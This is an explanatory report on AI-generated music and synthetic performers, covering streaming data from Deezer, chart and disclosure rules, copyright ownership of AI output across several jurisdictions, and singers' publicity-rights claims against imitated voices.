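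Many people also have AI music without realising it. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, while 74% of the streaming users in the survey thought they had none. Very little AI music is needed to produce the 57% figure, so it doesn't necessarily show widespread acceptance. If 0.3% of the songs in people's playlists were AI-generated and spread at random, someone with 280 songs would have a 57% chance of having at least one.

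### Uploads and streams

Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on how much AI music people upload and play. The later figures come from *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

| | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated tracks received each day | About 50,000 | Nearly 90,000 |
| Share of new uploads | 34% | Over 50% on peak days |
| Share of streams | About 0.5% | 1–3% |
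| Share of those streams that were fraudulent | Up to 70% | Up to 85% (in 2025) |

The number of AI tracks uploaded is a poor measure of demand because a track costs so little to make. If generating and uploading one costs 5 cents and each stream earns half a cent, roughly what a label received in Britain in 2021, ten plays would cover the cost. People will therefore keep uploading songs that almost nobody wants. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would delete AI tracks that were linked to fraud or had gone unplayed for at least six months, according to PCW Plus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) reports that almost 40% of the music released in July 2026 used AI. That figure includes songs whether or not anyone played them, and using AI can mean much less than generating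 the whole song.

Fraud also inflates the streaming figures. Fraudsters upload many tracks and program bots to play them, so they can collect a share of the royalty pool without any listeners. They keep the number of plays per track modest because that attracts less attention than millions of plays for one unknown song. Deezer withholds royalties on the fake streams it detects.

If AI tracks get 2% of Deezer's streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, real people listening to AI music account for only 0.3% of all streams. The true figure could be higher, because Deezer says "up to" 85% and its estimate is for 2025. Deezer also keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which must reduce listening. Even so, AI tracks' share of streams has at least doubled in a year, and some of that growth may be real demand.

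### Jacub's Swedish hit

The best evidence of real demand is "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I Know, You're Not Mine"), a folk-pop song credited to a singer named Jacub. It reached number one on Spotify's Swedish chart in January 2026 and number 14 in Norway. TechRepublic's *Bandcamp and Sweden Hit Back Against AI-Generated Music* (2026) calls it Sweden's biggest song of the year up to that point.

The journalist Emanuel Karlsten then looked up the song's registered authors. Four of the five had links to Stellar, a Danish music publisher, and two of them worked on visuals in its AI department, according to Music Business Worldwide's *AI-created track blocked from Sweden’s Official Charts*. Stellar replied that it had not paid for advertising and that Jacub was a project by experienced songwriters who had used AI only as a tool.

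Many of Jacub's early listeners probably didn't know he was artificial, like the people who heard unlabelled music in the experiments. Jacub's listeners also came back to the song, which had about 6.3 million plays when he had about 936,000 monthly listeners. That is roughly seven plays per listener, although some of the plays came from earlier months.

Jacub's hit was not worth much money. At half a cent per stream, its 6.3 million plays would bring the owner about $32,000. Stellar also could not easily repeat the success. Karlsten linked the same team to a Norwegian song by Ingrid Eikeland, apparently another synthetic singer, but that song had only about 102,000 streams. Stellar said it had found nearly 100 songs by other people trying to copy its approach.

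### Charts that need few sales

American chart hits by synthetic artists are less impressive. In 2025 "Walk My Walk", a country song by the AI act Breaking Rust, topped *Billboard*'s Country Digital Song Sales chart. A song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on that chart, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). At a typical $1.29 per download, that is about $1,300. Most people now stream songs instead of buying them, so a small group of enthusiasts, or the song's own makers, can have a large effect on the chart.

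In 2025, Xania Monet also reached number one on a download chart, *Billboard*'s R&B Digital Song Sales. Her song "How Was I Supposed to Know?" entered the Adult R&B Airplay chart at number 30, which is a better sign that audiences accept her, because radio stations risk losing listeners if they play songs their audience dislikes. Still, radio listeners don't have to choose or pay for the songs they hear.

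Owners of AI artists have some reason to worry that audiences won't pay for their work. In a 2021 study by Tigre Moura and Maw, which Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri summarise, people had little intention of buying AI music, even though knowing that AI was involved did not change how they rated it. Liking a song may therefore not be enough to make fans spend money, especially on merchandise or concert tickets.

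### Synthetic actors

Most of the reaction to Tilly Norwood has come from people who would compete with her. Besides SAG-AFTRA, her critics include the British actors' union Equity and actors such as Emily Blunt and Whoopi Goldberg (Woodbridge and O'Hare, *Dream Machine*, 2026). These objections don't show whether viewers would watch her.

Audiences may find AI actors harder to accept than AI singers. People often play music while doing something else, but a film audience may look at an actor's face for two hours and notice any odd movement. But film audiences have long accepted animated characters, and fans of PLAVE and hololive buy tickets and merchandise without seeing a human face. Viewers could accept an AI actor more easily in a cartoonish comedy than in a serious drama, where they need to believe in the performance.

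Microdrama producers may learn whether audiences accept AI performers sooner than Hollywood does. They can see exactly where viewers stop watching, and many charge for the later episodes. They could release one version of a story with human actors and another with AI performers, label both, and compare how many people pay to see the end.

### What disclosure costs the owner

If listeners like a synthetic singer less once they know it is synthetic, disclosure rules reduce the owner's gain from replacing a human. In the calm-music experiment, 41% of people who knew which track was AI-generated preferred it, compared with 69% of those who heard the tracks without labels. If revenue fell in the same proportion, a synthetic singer that would otherwise have earned as much as a human would earn 59% as much. That is above the 52% it needed to break even in the illustrative example but below the 61–64%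 implied by real contracts. With the upbeat music, the same calculation gives 95%, so disclosure would hardly reduce revenue.

Being left out of recommendations could hurt an AI act more than being labeled as AI, because new acts depend on recommendations to find listeners. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and plans to let users remove them from search results by the end of 2026. Bandcamp, a site where fans buy music directly from artists, went further in January 2026 and said it would remove music it suspected was AI-generated.

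Chart rules take publicity away from AI-generated songs. Jacub's song never appeared on Sweden's official chart because IFPI Sweden, the trade body that compiles it, excludes songs that are "mainly AI-generated". In July 2026 the three major labels proposed similar rules for charts worldwide. To qualify, a song would have to be primarily the work of a human, use only properly licensed AI tools, and be free of streaming fraud. Large independent labels also backed common standards, according to *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards* (Houghton, 2026). The IFPI's principles are reaching charts in several regions, including 13 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, according to Mixmag MENA's *IFPI sets new principles for AI-generated music to qualify for official charts*.

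Australia's record industry association took those principles into account when it banned wholly AI-generated tracks from its charts in August, according to Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026). A song whose makers used AI for support can still qualify if it is "substantially human made" (Washenko, *Australia's recording association bans AI-made music from charts*, 2026).

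The majors' proposal would protect their existing singers from competition, but it would also keep a fully synthetic star of their own off the charts. They probably wouldn't support it if they planned to launch many such stars soon. Acts like Lynn, whose songs have human writers and an AI voice, are harder to classify. An owner could try to qualify for the charts by hiring more people to write, play or produce, but this would reduce the savings.

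Labelling AI music raises the same problem of deciding what counts as AI music. In July 2026 the IFPI and its American counterpart, the RIAA, introduced two categories of label for recordings made with AI. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), an opinion piece, criticises the new labelling and chart rules for covering only the recording and not AI's part in writing the song. A human singer could therefore record a song written largely by AI without the listener knowing. Labelling rules are also harder to enforce when people and software share the work. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that AI-assisted tracks remain harder to detect than fully generated ones, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026).

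Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose clearly when they knowingly use a synthetic performer in an advertisement. The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 after that. This is very little compared with the cost of most campaigns, though bad publicity might hurt a brand more. The law doesn't apply to audio advertisements. It also exempts advertisements for films, programmes and games if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself, so a studio could show a film's synthetic actor in the trailer without a notice.

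Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, covers much more than advertising. It requires suppliers of AI generators to mark their output so that software can recognise it, though the EU gave suppliers with products already on the market a few extra months to comply. If song generators add reliable marks, streaming services will find it much easier to identify synthetic singers, even when the owner doesn't disclose that they are synthetic.

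The Act also requires anyone who publishes a "deep fake" to disclose it, though the duty is lighter for obviously artistic or fictional works. The definition covers AI-generated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely seem authentic. A synthetic singer who resembles no real person may fall outside it, even if most listeners think the singer is real.

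Companies must also make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. This hardly affects Particle6, because people who pay to talk to Tilly Norwood already know that she is artificial. The rules are a much bigger problem for the owner of an act like Jacub, who became popular before the public knew that he was AI-generated.

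## Can a company own what the AI generates?

In the United States, a company can own the parts of a synthetic artist's work that people create, such as lyrics, but probably not a melody, vocal or face that a generator produces from written prompts. A rival can copy the unprotected parts for free. British law gives recordings more protection, and European Union law may too. Trademarks and contracts protect some of what copyright doesn't cover, and a company can bring most of the rest under copyright by paying people to do more of the creative work.

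### Stephen Thaler's machine

American copyright covers only expression that a person created, a rule known as human authorship. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this rule in 2019, when he tried to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" with the U.S. Copyright Office. He listed his software, the Creativity Machine, as the only author and himself as the owner. The Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

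The judges relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. A copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, the author's family can inherit some of the rights, and an owner has to sign a document to transfer the copyright. A machine has no lifespan, family or signature. The judges also noted that wherever the Act mentions machines, it means tools that people use.

Thaler's other argument matters more to record labels. He claimed that the picture was a work made for hire, with the Creativity Machine as his employee, so he owned it from the start. The court replied that even a work made for hire needs a human creator. A label therefore can't become the author of a song just by owning the generator.

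The case did not settle what happens when a person uses AI and claims to be the author, as almost any label would. Thaler had told the Office the machine made the picture on its own. He later argued he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late. The D.C. Circuit said people can hold copyright in work they make with AI's help, but it did not decide how much help is too much. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it.

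### How much a person has to contribute

The U.S. Copyright Office gives the fullest official answer in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), a report on which AI-assisted works qualify for copyright. The Office decides case by case, but its main conclusion is that prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the result for it to qualify, at least with the generators available at the time.

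The US Copyright Office tried a prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday paper. The image included all of that, but also a breed, a pose, a facial expression and a stray human hand that the prompt hadn't specified. This example comes from *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, by the Copyright Alliance, an American group that represents copyright owners. Rewriting the prompt many times doesn't strengthen a copyright claim, because the Office regards this as "re-rolling the dice".

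Earlier guidance from the Copyright Office compared a prompt to the instructions a customer gives a commissioned artist. *The Copyright Office and the First Two AI Reports* (Townsend Gard and Mgbojikwe, 2025) reprints the passage, which covers music as well as words and pictures. For example, a customer who asks a composer for a sad ballad about a divorce supplies an idea, but the composer chooses the notes.

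The Office considers the user's claim even weaker if the software rewrites the prompt before using it, according to a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Suno appears to do this. Its chief executive has described the system expanding a phrase such as "1990s hip-hop" into more detailed cues.

One way a person can still get copyright is to give the generator something original that remains recognisable in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses and had AI turn the drawing into a realistic picture, *Rose Enigma*. The Copyright Office registered the picture, but only for the parts of the drawing still visible in it, such as the outline of the mask and the position of the leaves. It excluded the realistic lighting and the three-dimensional nose and lips, which the software added. By the same reasoning, a songwriter who uploads a demo to Suno should keep the rights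 to any of the demo's melody that listeners can still hear in the output. The makers of TaTa, Timbaland's synthetic singer, start from demos, so they may own more of their songs than someone who only types prompts.

Choosing and arranging AI output can also qualify for copyright, but the protection is narrow. Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* has human-written text and AI-generated images. The Office registered the text and the arrangement of the images, but not the images themselves, so anyone is free to copy a single image. A producer who compiled an album from generated instrumentals might likewise own the selection and running order but none of the tracks.

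Editing the output can create copyright in the changes. A producer who rewrites a generated chorus, replaces the bass line or adds a real guitar part would own those changes if they were creative enough. Correcting the volume probably wouldn't be creative enough.

After health problems left the country star Randy Travis with limited speech, a production team recorded another singer and used AI to make the vocal sound like him. The Copyright Office treats this as using AI as a tool, according to an interview published by the Library of Congress (2025). Travis's record digitally replicates a real singer's voice, but a company could presumably use the same method to give a session singer's performance an invented voice.

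Copyright exists without registration, but American owners generally have to register before they can sue. Applicants must exclude AI-generated parts that are more than trivial from their claims. The Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material by January 2025, and more than 7,000 by May 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *Senators Defend Copyright Office Independence* (2026). This is still a small number for an agency that examines about half a million applications a year.

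ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *US Copyright Office registers sound recording of opera* (2025) reports that one of those registrations was for *Senzia Opera*, a sound recording with AI-generated "music and singing voices". Under the Office's rules, the registration should cover only what a person arranged or added, so it is not evidence that anyone owns the voices.

### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

The artist Jason Allen is asking a court to reject the Office's view of prompts. In 2022 Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair for "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", a picture of women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing opera. To make it, Allen entered at least 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney, which offered four images at a time and could produce variations on any of them. Allen then chose one, touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it.

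Allen's copyright application didn't mention AI, but the picture was famous enough that the Copyright Office found out. The Office offered to register Allen's own edits if he gave up any claim to the Midjourney image. He refused, and in September 2024 he sued.

Allen relies largely on a comparison with photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, had chosen the pose, costume and lighting. Allen argues that he made similar choices about the subject, colours, period and mood. He adds that photographers keep their rights when a lucky accident improves a shot, and that courts require very little creativity. In his view, the Office invented its test, because nothing in the Copyright Act restricts the tools an author can use. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025) sets out these arguments, and IPWatchdog's *AI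 Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) adds the argument that applying the test consistently would cancel many existing copyrights.

In its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office accepts that the picture is creative but denies that Allen created most of it. It argues that his descriptions of mood and period were ideas, which copyright doesn't cover, and that the number of attempts is irrelevant because copyright doesn't reward effort. To show how little prompts control, the Office points to twelve images Midjourney made from the words "celadon owl pitcher". All showed a green owl-shaped jug, but the shape, the shade of green and the eyes differed every time. Midjourney warned users in its instructions that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

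The Office has the better argument about this version of Midjourney. Sarony could move Wilde's arm without changing anything else, but Allen could only accept a whole image or try again. Nothing in the record indicates that the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the last one. Photography cases also help Allen less than he suggests, because courts protect only the photographer's own contribution. In one case the Office cites, a court held that the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter did not cover their pose or clothes. So even if Allen won the argument about photography, he could still own very little of his picture.

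Allen also weakened his case by keeping his prompts secret. He said revealing them would be like "explaining a magic trick", but without them the Office could not compare what he asked for with what he got. This matters in court because the judge is reviewing whether the Office acted reasonably on the information it had, rather than deciding the question afresh.

The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still undecided on 7 July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) came out. Another case concerns material that a person fed into the software. In May 2026, Ankit Sahni sued the Copyright Office for refusing to register "Suryast", a picture that an AI painting app made from his sunset photograph, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from May 2026* (2026).

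If the Office wins Allen's case, the ruling might soon be a poor guide to new music software. The Office told the court that the case doesn't concern newer image generators that let users change a picture step by step in plain English. Suno's latest version raises the same issue because it lets users edit a song and work on separate tracks. A producer who can have the software change one note and nothing else has much more of the control that Allen lacked.

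### A Xania Monet song, layer by layer

Xania Monet's songs show how ownership works when a person, Telisha Jones, writes the lyrics and prompts Suno for the rest. The table applies if Jones has not supplied a melody or edited Suno's output, and if the character's picture also came from prompts.

| Layer | Protection in the United States | What a rival could copy |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | Copyright | The subject and ideas, but not the words |
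| Melody and arrangement | Probably none | The whole tune, with new words |
| Vocal and recording | Probably none, apart from the lyrics in them | The backing track and any wordless singing |
| Sound of the voice | No copyright | A similar voice singing other songs |
| Character image | Little or no copyright, but perhaps a trademark | The picture, if buyers would not think the product was Monet's |
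| Artist name | A trademark, if the owner uses it to sell music | The name in a review, but not for a rival singer |

Jones's lyrics also help protect the rest of the song. Anyone who uploads an exact copy of the song copies her words too, so she or the label holding her rights can object. To avoid this, the copier would have to remove the vocal, which is easy with current software, and use only the backing track. Instrumental music has no lyrics to protect it, so makers of AI background music have the weakest position.

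A human singer could also release a cover. American law lets anyone record a song that is already on sale if they pay the songwriter a fixed royalty. Jones would have a good claim to payment for her words but a weak one for the generated tune.

Some of these gaps would exist even if a human sang the songs. A US recording copyright covers only the recorded sounds, so it doesn't stop a rival from imitating them in a new recording. No one can copyright the sound of a voice either. A human singer may have other rights against an imitator, but Monet has none because it is not a person.

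Hallwood, Monet's record company, therefore can't have bought everything a label usually gets from a singer. It may have a valid contract covering the lyrics, the name and Jones's future work, but anyone in the United States can probably copy the recordings legally if they remove the words.

The songs of Lynn, the AI singer developed by Cheerful Music, have stronger copyright protection because human songwriters write all of them. A rival would need permission to use the tune as well as the words. Only her generated vocal and any generated backing would be at risk of being copied without permission.

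Tilly Norwood's face has the same problem as Allen's picture. The Office would regard Eline van der Velden as choosing from what the software offered, however many versions she tried. Her film *Misaligned* should be much easier to own, because people are writing and editing it and copyright would cover their work. A pirate who copied the film would infringe even if no one owned a particular shot of Norwood. Performance capture would add protection. The D.C. Circuit contrasted Thaler's picture with a 2018 case in which a court held that companies can copyright work made with motion-capture software.

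### Why streaming services still pay

A song can earn money without copyright. The uploader promises that they have the right to release the recording, and a distributor delivers it to a streaming service. The service counts the streams and pays the distributor the recording's share of the royalty pool, as their contract requires. The distributor then pays the uploader. Normally, none of these steps requires proof of who composed the melody.

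Services could in theory stop paying for music that nobody owns, but they would have to work out how each song was made. Writing the lyrics alone would often give someone a claim. For now, it is simpler to pay every supplier under the same terms and make exceptions for fraud.

The uploader has more trouble when somebody else uploads the same instrumental. The usual remedy is a copyright takedown notice, but American law requires the sender to act for someone who owns an exclusive right in the material. A knowingly false claim can make the sender liable for damages. Without copyright, the uploader depends on the service to remove duplicates under its own rules. If it doesn't, the two recordings compete for the same listeners.

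Some income depends more directly on copyright. American internet radio stations pay royalties under a licence that covers only copyrighted recordings. Songwriters also collect money for broadcasts and concerts through societies that register their songs. *Songwriting 2.0*, an article in a law school's entertainment review, points out that such a society could refuse to register an AI arrangement, even if a person wrote the original song. In October 2025 the main American and Canadian societies said they would register partly AI-generated songs but not wholly AI-generated ones.

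Weak ownership would also lower the price a buyer would pay for a catalogue. Suppose a recording will earn $100,000 next year and 10% less each year after that. At the 9% cost of capital that the major labels use, it is worth $100,000 ÷ (0.09 + 0.10), or about $526,000. If free copies made its income fall by 30% a year instead, it would be worth $100,000 ÷ (0.09 + 0.30), or about $256,000, which is less than half as much.

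### Contracts, trademarks and secrets

A contract can settle who receives the money from a song, stop an employee from taking the project files to a competitor, and require a distributor or film-maker to pay for a recording that has no copyright. But it only binds people who agreed to it, not a stranger who finds the recording online.

A generator's terms of service also can't create a copyright where the law doesn't provide one. Many AI companies give paying users any rights that exist in the output, or permission to use it commercially. Such terms can keep the AI company from claiming a share of a hit. Suno restricts its free users to non-commercial use. Terms can change, so a label should keep a copy of those that applied when it made each song.

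Trademarks are better suited to protecting a persona. A trademark covers a name, logo or image that tells buyers who supplied a product, and it can last as long as the owner keeps using it. The owner of "Xania Monet" could stop another company from selling songs or concert tickets under that name or a confusingly similar one. Van der Velden's comparison of Norwood to Mickey Mouse is apt because Disney still owns trademarks in Mickey, even though the copyright in his earliest films ended in 2024.

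A trademark doesn't prevent people from copying the music. A rival could release the same generated instrumental under a different name, as long as buyers didn't think it came from Monet. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that a company can't use trademark law to stop uncredited copying of a work whose copyright has expired, and courts would probably treat a work that never had a copyright the same way.

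Before release, a label can keep its prompts, voice samples and unfinished tracks secret, and it may be able to sue an employee who leaks them. This secrecy would make it harder for a rival to continue the series with exactly the same voice. Once the songs are public, though, the rival can train a voice model on them. Too much secrecy also makes ownership harder to prove, as Allen found when he would not show the Copyright Office his prompts.

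### Britain and the European Union

When a computer generates a song, book or picture without a human author, section 9(3) of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives the copyright to whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating it. That copyright lasts for 50 years. On the most natural reading, this could give Jones or her label rights in a generated melody that American law would leave free to copy.

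There are two serious doubts about this. First, the person who made the arrangements could be either the user or the company that built the generator. In a 2006 case about a video game, the High Court chose the programmer over the player, although a songwriter who prompts for hours has a better claim than someone playing a game. Second, a British court will normally protect a song only if it is the author's own intellectual creation, and it is hard to see how a work with no human author can meet that standard.

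The British government may abolish the rule before a court resolves these doubts. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, it favoured abolishing the rule unless someone could show that it was useful, and it appears to have kept that position in its March 2026 report on copyright and AI. Abolishing the rule would require legislation and would not affect works in which a person used AI as a tool.

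British law protects recordings separately from the music, and this protection is much more promising for a label. A sound recording doesn't have to be original, as long as it isn't a copy of an earlier one. The law treats the producer as its author, and defines the producer as the person who made the arrangements necessary for the recording, which can be a company. A label that commissioned, generated and released a track could therefore argue that it owns the recording for 70 years after release, even if nobody owns the tune.

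EU law allows a similar argument because it gives producers of recordings a related right that doesn't depend on authorship. Under the international treaty on recordings, the producer is whoever takes the initiative and responsibility for first fixing the sounds in a recording. The treaty also covers a "representation" of sounds, which helps the argument because a song generator creates a digital file without anyone making a noise. Musicians have made records entirely on computers for decades, and labels claim the usual rights in those.

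The main objection is that the EU right exists to protect investment, as the EU's Court of Justice explained in 2019 in a dispute over a two-second sample from the German band Kraftwerk. A label that spent $200,000 developing and promoting a singer looks much more like the investor lawmakers had in mind than someone who generated a thousand tracks for a few cents each, though a court might not count the money spent on promotion. The AI company could also claim to be the producer because it paid for the system that made the sounds, unless its terms gave the right to the user.

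If the argument succeeds, a label could stop people in Europe from reposting a generated instrumental that they could freely copy in the United States. It might also stop them from taking recognisable samples. The right would be valuable because much of a successful singer's income comes from abroad. But it would cover only that recording, so a competitor could still record its own version of the tune or generate something similar, unless the label also had copyright in the composition.

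Copyright in AI-generated work is difficult to get in the EU, where a work has to reflect a person's free and creative choices. In 2023 a court in Prague refused to protect an image made with DALL-E because the claimant had not proved any creative contribution to it.

### China and India

Chinese courts have been more willing to treat prompting as authorship. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a man who had used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman. It held that he had expressed his own aesthetic choices through his prompts, his settings and the changes he made after seeing the first results. The court ordered the blogger who had used the picture without permission to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

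Later claimants have had to prove more. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to Midjourney images of butterfly-shaped chairs because she could not produce records of how she had made them. The Beijing Internet Court reached a similar result that year in a case about a picture of a cat pendant. A company that hoped to rely on Chinese law would therefore need to save its prompts, settings and rejected versions as it worked. The Beijing court's approach could also help the owner of a fully synthetic singer. Unlike the owner of the digital woman Ada, that owner would have no employee's performance to claim.

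Indian copyright law has a rule similar to Britain's, which treats the person who causes a computer-generated work to be created as its author. This seems to favour the user of a song generator. India's copyright office registered Sahni's "Suryast" in 2020 with the AI app as co-author, then moved to withdraw the registration the next year. The case suggests that registration offers little security if officials later change their minds about AI.

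### Why a company would keep some people

Weak ownership makes a synthetic artist less valuable, but companies still have a reason to try one. In the illustrative example, the owned act breaks even at 52% of the human act's revenue. If it would otherwise earn as much as the human act, copying would have to cut its revenue by 48% to cancel the saving. Few new songs attract that much copying, and lyrics protect most of those that do.

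The loss grows over time. A label that generated everything would never have to return the masters to a singer, but it might have no exclusive rights to them. It would do best with acts that earned their money quickly.

The obvious solution is to have people create the songs, which need not cost much. A label could hire a songwriter to write the words and tune, record a session singer, and use AI to change the singer's voice into the artist's. The Randy Travis example suggests that American copyright would then cover the recording as well as the song. At the union's television minimum of $1,391 for a soloist's session, the singer would cost $16,692 for twelve songs if each took one session. That would raise the revenue the owned act needs by only about 1.5 percentage points. The label would also have to pay the songwriter, but it often needs one for a human singer too.

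Altering a session singer's voice makes a synthetic artist more like an avatar act, but gives the singer little power. Listeners would know only the altered voice, so the label could hire another singer for the next album. The label would still need a contract that clearly transferred the singer's rights.

Songwriters would gain more from the rule. If the words and tune are what a label can most securely own in a song, the songwriters can ask for a better deal, like Romel Murphy's songwriters, who keep a stake in the masters. A label could reduce their bargaining power by putting them on salary, but it could not drop them without losing the protection they provide.

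Some lawyers want copyright to cover more of what AI users make. *AI and the Sound of Music* (2024), an essay in *The Yale Law Journal*, argues for a broad idea of authorship and for rules that don't depend on the technology. Others have proposed a special right for AI-generated works, shorter than copyright, to encourage companies to produce them. The Copyright Alliance reports that the Copyright Office rejected that idea, partly because a flood of such works could weaken people's incentive to create. Either broader copyright or a special right would give labels less reason to hire songwriters.

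Better software could have the same effect without a change in the law. The Office has said it might reach a different conclusion about prompts if a generator followed them closely enough. If one employee directed the melody and vocals line by line and saved a record of each decision, the label might then own a copyright in the whole song.

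## When does a synthetic artist violate a real performer's rights?

A company can usually make a synthetic singer who resembles many real ones, but it takes a legal risk if listeners recognise one real person in the voice. The risk is greater if the company uses that person's name or puts the imitation in an advertisement. Several governments have passed or proposed laws against unauthorised digital replicas. These laws do little to restrict synthetic voices made by training software on thousands of singers, and those singers rarely control the training because labels own most of their recordings.

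### Imitating a recording

Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act lets anyone imitate a recording, however closely, as long as they don't copy its actual sounds. A producer who samples a singer's record may need the label's permission, but one who hires a sound-alike to sing the same line needs permission only for the words and tune.

The rock band the Romantics sued the games company Activision over a soundalike recording in *Guitar Hero*. Activision had licensed their song "What I Like About You" and recorded a very close cover for the game. The band argued that players would think they were hearing the original. In 2008 a federal judge in Michigan ruled for Activision, partly because the state had never recognised a right in the sound of a performer's voice, and partly because the game was a creative work with free-speech protection.

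### Bette Midler and Tom Waits

Singers have done better under state laws on the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity. In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a commercial for Ford, but her manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to imitate Midler's record as closely as she could.

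In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that Bette Midler could sue under California law over a commercial that imitated her voice. Copyright did not help her, because Ford's advertising agency had licensed the song and made its own recording. But the court held that no one may deliberately imitate a singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000 against the agency.

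Tom Waits, who refused on principle to make advertisements, won much more when he sued the snack company Frito-Lay and its agency over a Doritos radio commercial in which another singer copied his gravelly voice. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) the same court upheld about $2.4m in damages for the imitation, of which $2m was punitive. Waits had no claim over his style, so other singers could still sing gruffly over a jazz band. He won because people who knew his voice would have believed he was singing.

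California law protects a performer's appearance broadly. In 1992 a federal appeals court let Vanna White, who turned the letters on *Wheel of Fortune*, sue Samsung over an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig beside a similar board. The robot had no human face, but viewers could easily tell it represented her. A studio therefore can't rule out a lawsuit just by changing a synthetic actor's nose if everything else identifies one star.

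A performer who objects to a synthetic artist in the United States has several possible claims:

| Claim | What the performer has to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in a recording | Someone copied the actual sounds, and the performer owns them | Imitation is legal, and a label usually owns the recording |
| California's rule on imitated voices | The voice is distinctive and widely known, and someone deliberately imitated it to sell a product | It gives little help to unknown singers |
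| New York's publicity law | Someone used a recognisable voice or picture in the state for advertising or trade, without written consent | It may not cover songs and films themselves |
| False endorsement under federal law | The public would probably think the performer had approved the product | It works best for celebrities in advertisements |

Midler and Waits both sued over advertisements. A court might also treat a song by a synthetic singer as a product, but American judges give songs and films more free-speech protection than commercials. A label that released an album in a voice like Midler's would have a better defence than Ford's advertising agency had, at least under these older rules.

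### A voice learned from thousands of singers

If a song generator learns from 50,000 singers and produces a voice that listeners can't connect with any of them, a claim over an imitated voice would almost certainly fail. Each singer may have contributed something to the voice, but none can show that the public would recognise them in it. Suing together wouldn't help, because listeners still wouldn't recognise any of the singers.

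However, a generator trained on many singers might still produce a near-perfect copy of one, especially if the user asks for it. What listeners hear and what the maker intended are therefore more important than the number of singers in the training data. Prompts would be useful evidence of intent. It is hard to deny deliberate imitation when the prompt contains a singer's name, whereas a request for "a husky soul singer" only describes a type.

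The R&B singer Victoria Monét told *Vanity Fair* that her likeness to the AI-generated singer Xania Monet felt "uncanny" and that she found it hard to believe nobody had used her name in a prompt. She couldn't say for certain that the software had learned from her music. The shared surname might give her a stronger legal claim than the voice if she could show that the name misled people.

Actors have similar suspicions about faces. In 2025 the Scottish actor Briony Monroe said that Tilly Norwood looked and moved like her. Particle6 denied using her likeness and said it had designed Norwood from scratch. Monroe would have trouble proving that the company used her likeness, since the resemblance could be a coincidence and only Particle6 has the prompts and rejected versions.

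Accidental resemblances could become common if companies launch many synthetic artists. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 10,000 well-known singers and that a new synthetic voice has a 1 in 100,000 chance of sounding just like any particular one. The voice would have about a 10% chance of matching at least one singer, and a company with 40 such voices would have about a 98% chance of at least one match. The company could avoid most matches by testing voices on listeners before release. An accidental match probably wouldn't break California's rule, which requires deliberate imitation, but the company would lose that defence if it kept using the voice after the singer complained.

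### "I Run"

Many listeners thought the singer Jorja Smith was the vocalist on "I Run", a 2025 dance track by the British project HAVEN. Harrison Walker, one of the producers, had recorded the vocal himself and used Suno to turn his voice into a woman's. The song had millions of plays on TikTok before its official release on 10 October, and Smith posted a video to say that it wasn't her, according to The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025).

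Walker and his co-producer, Jacob Donaghue, said they had asked Suno for "soulful vocal samples" without mentioning Smith. But HAVEN. used the hashtag #JorjaSmith to promote the song, and the pair never denied in their videos that she was the singer. A spokesperson told *Billboard* that they were "just embracing that it does sound like her".

In mid-November TikTok and the streaming services removed the track after record industry bodies complained, and the British and American chart companies refused to list it. Spotify said it had paid no royalties on the song's streams, according to a statement from Smith's label, FAMM, in Music Business Worldwide's *Jorja Smith’s label FAMM seeks share of royalties*. FAMM also alleged that HAVEN. had used four distributors to get around the usual takedown procedures.

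HAVEN. re-recorded the vocal with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon, and released the new version on 24 November. It entered the British Top 40 within days. The producers had lost the first version's Spotify royalties but kept much of its publicity.

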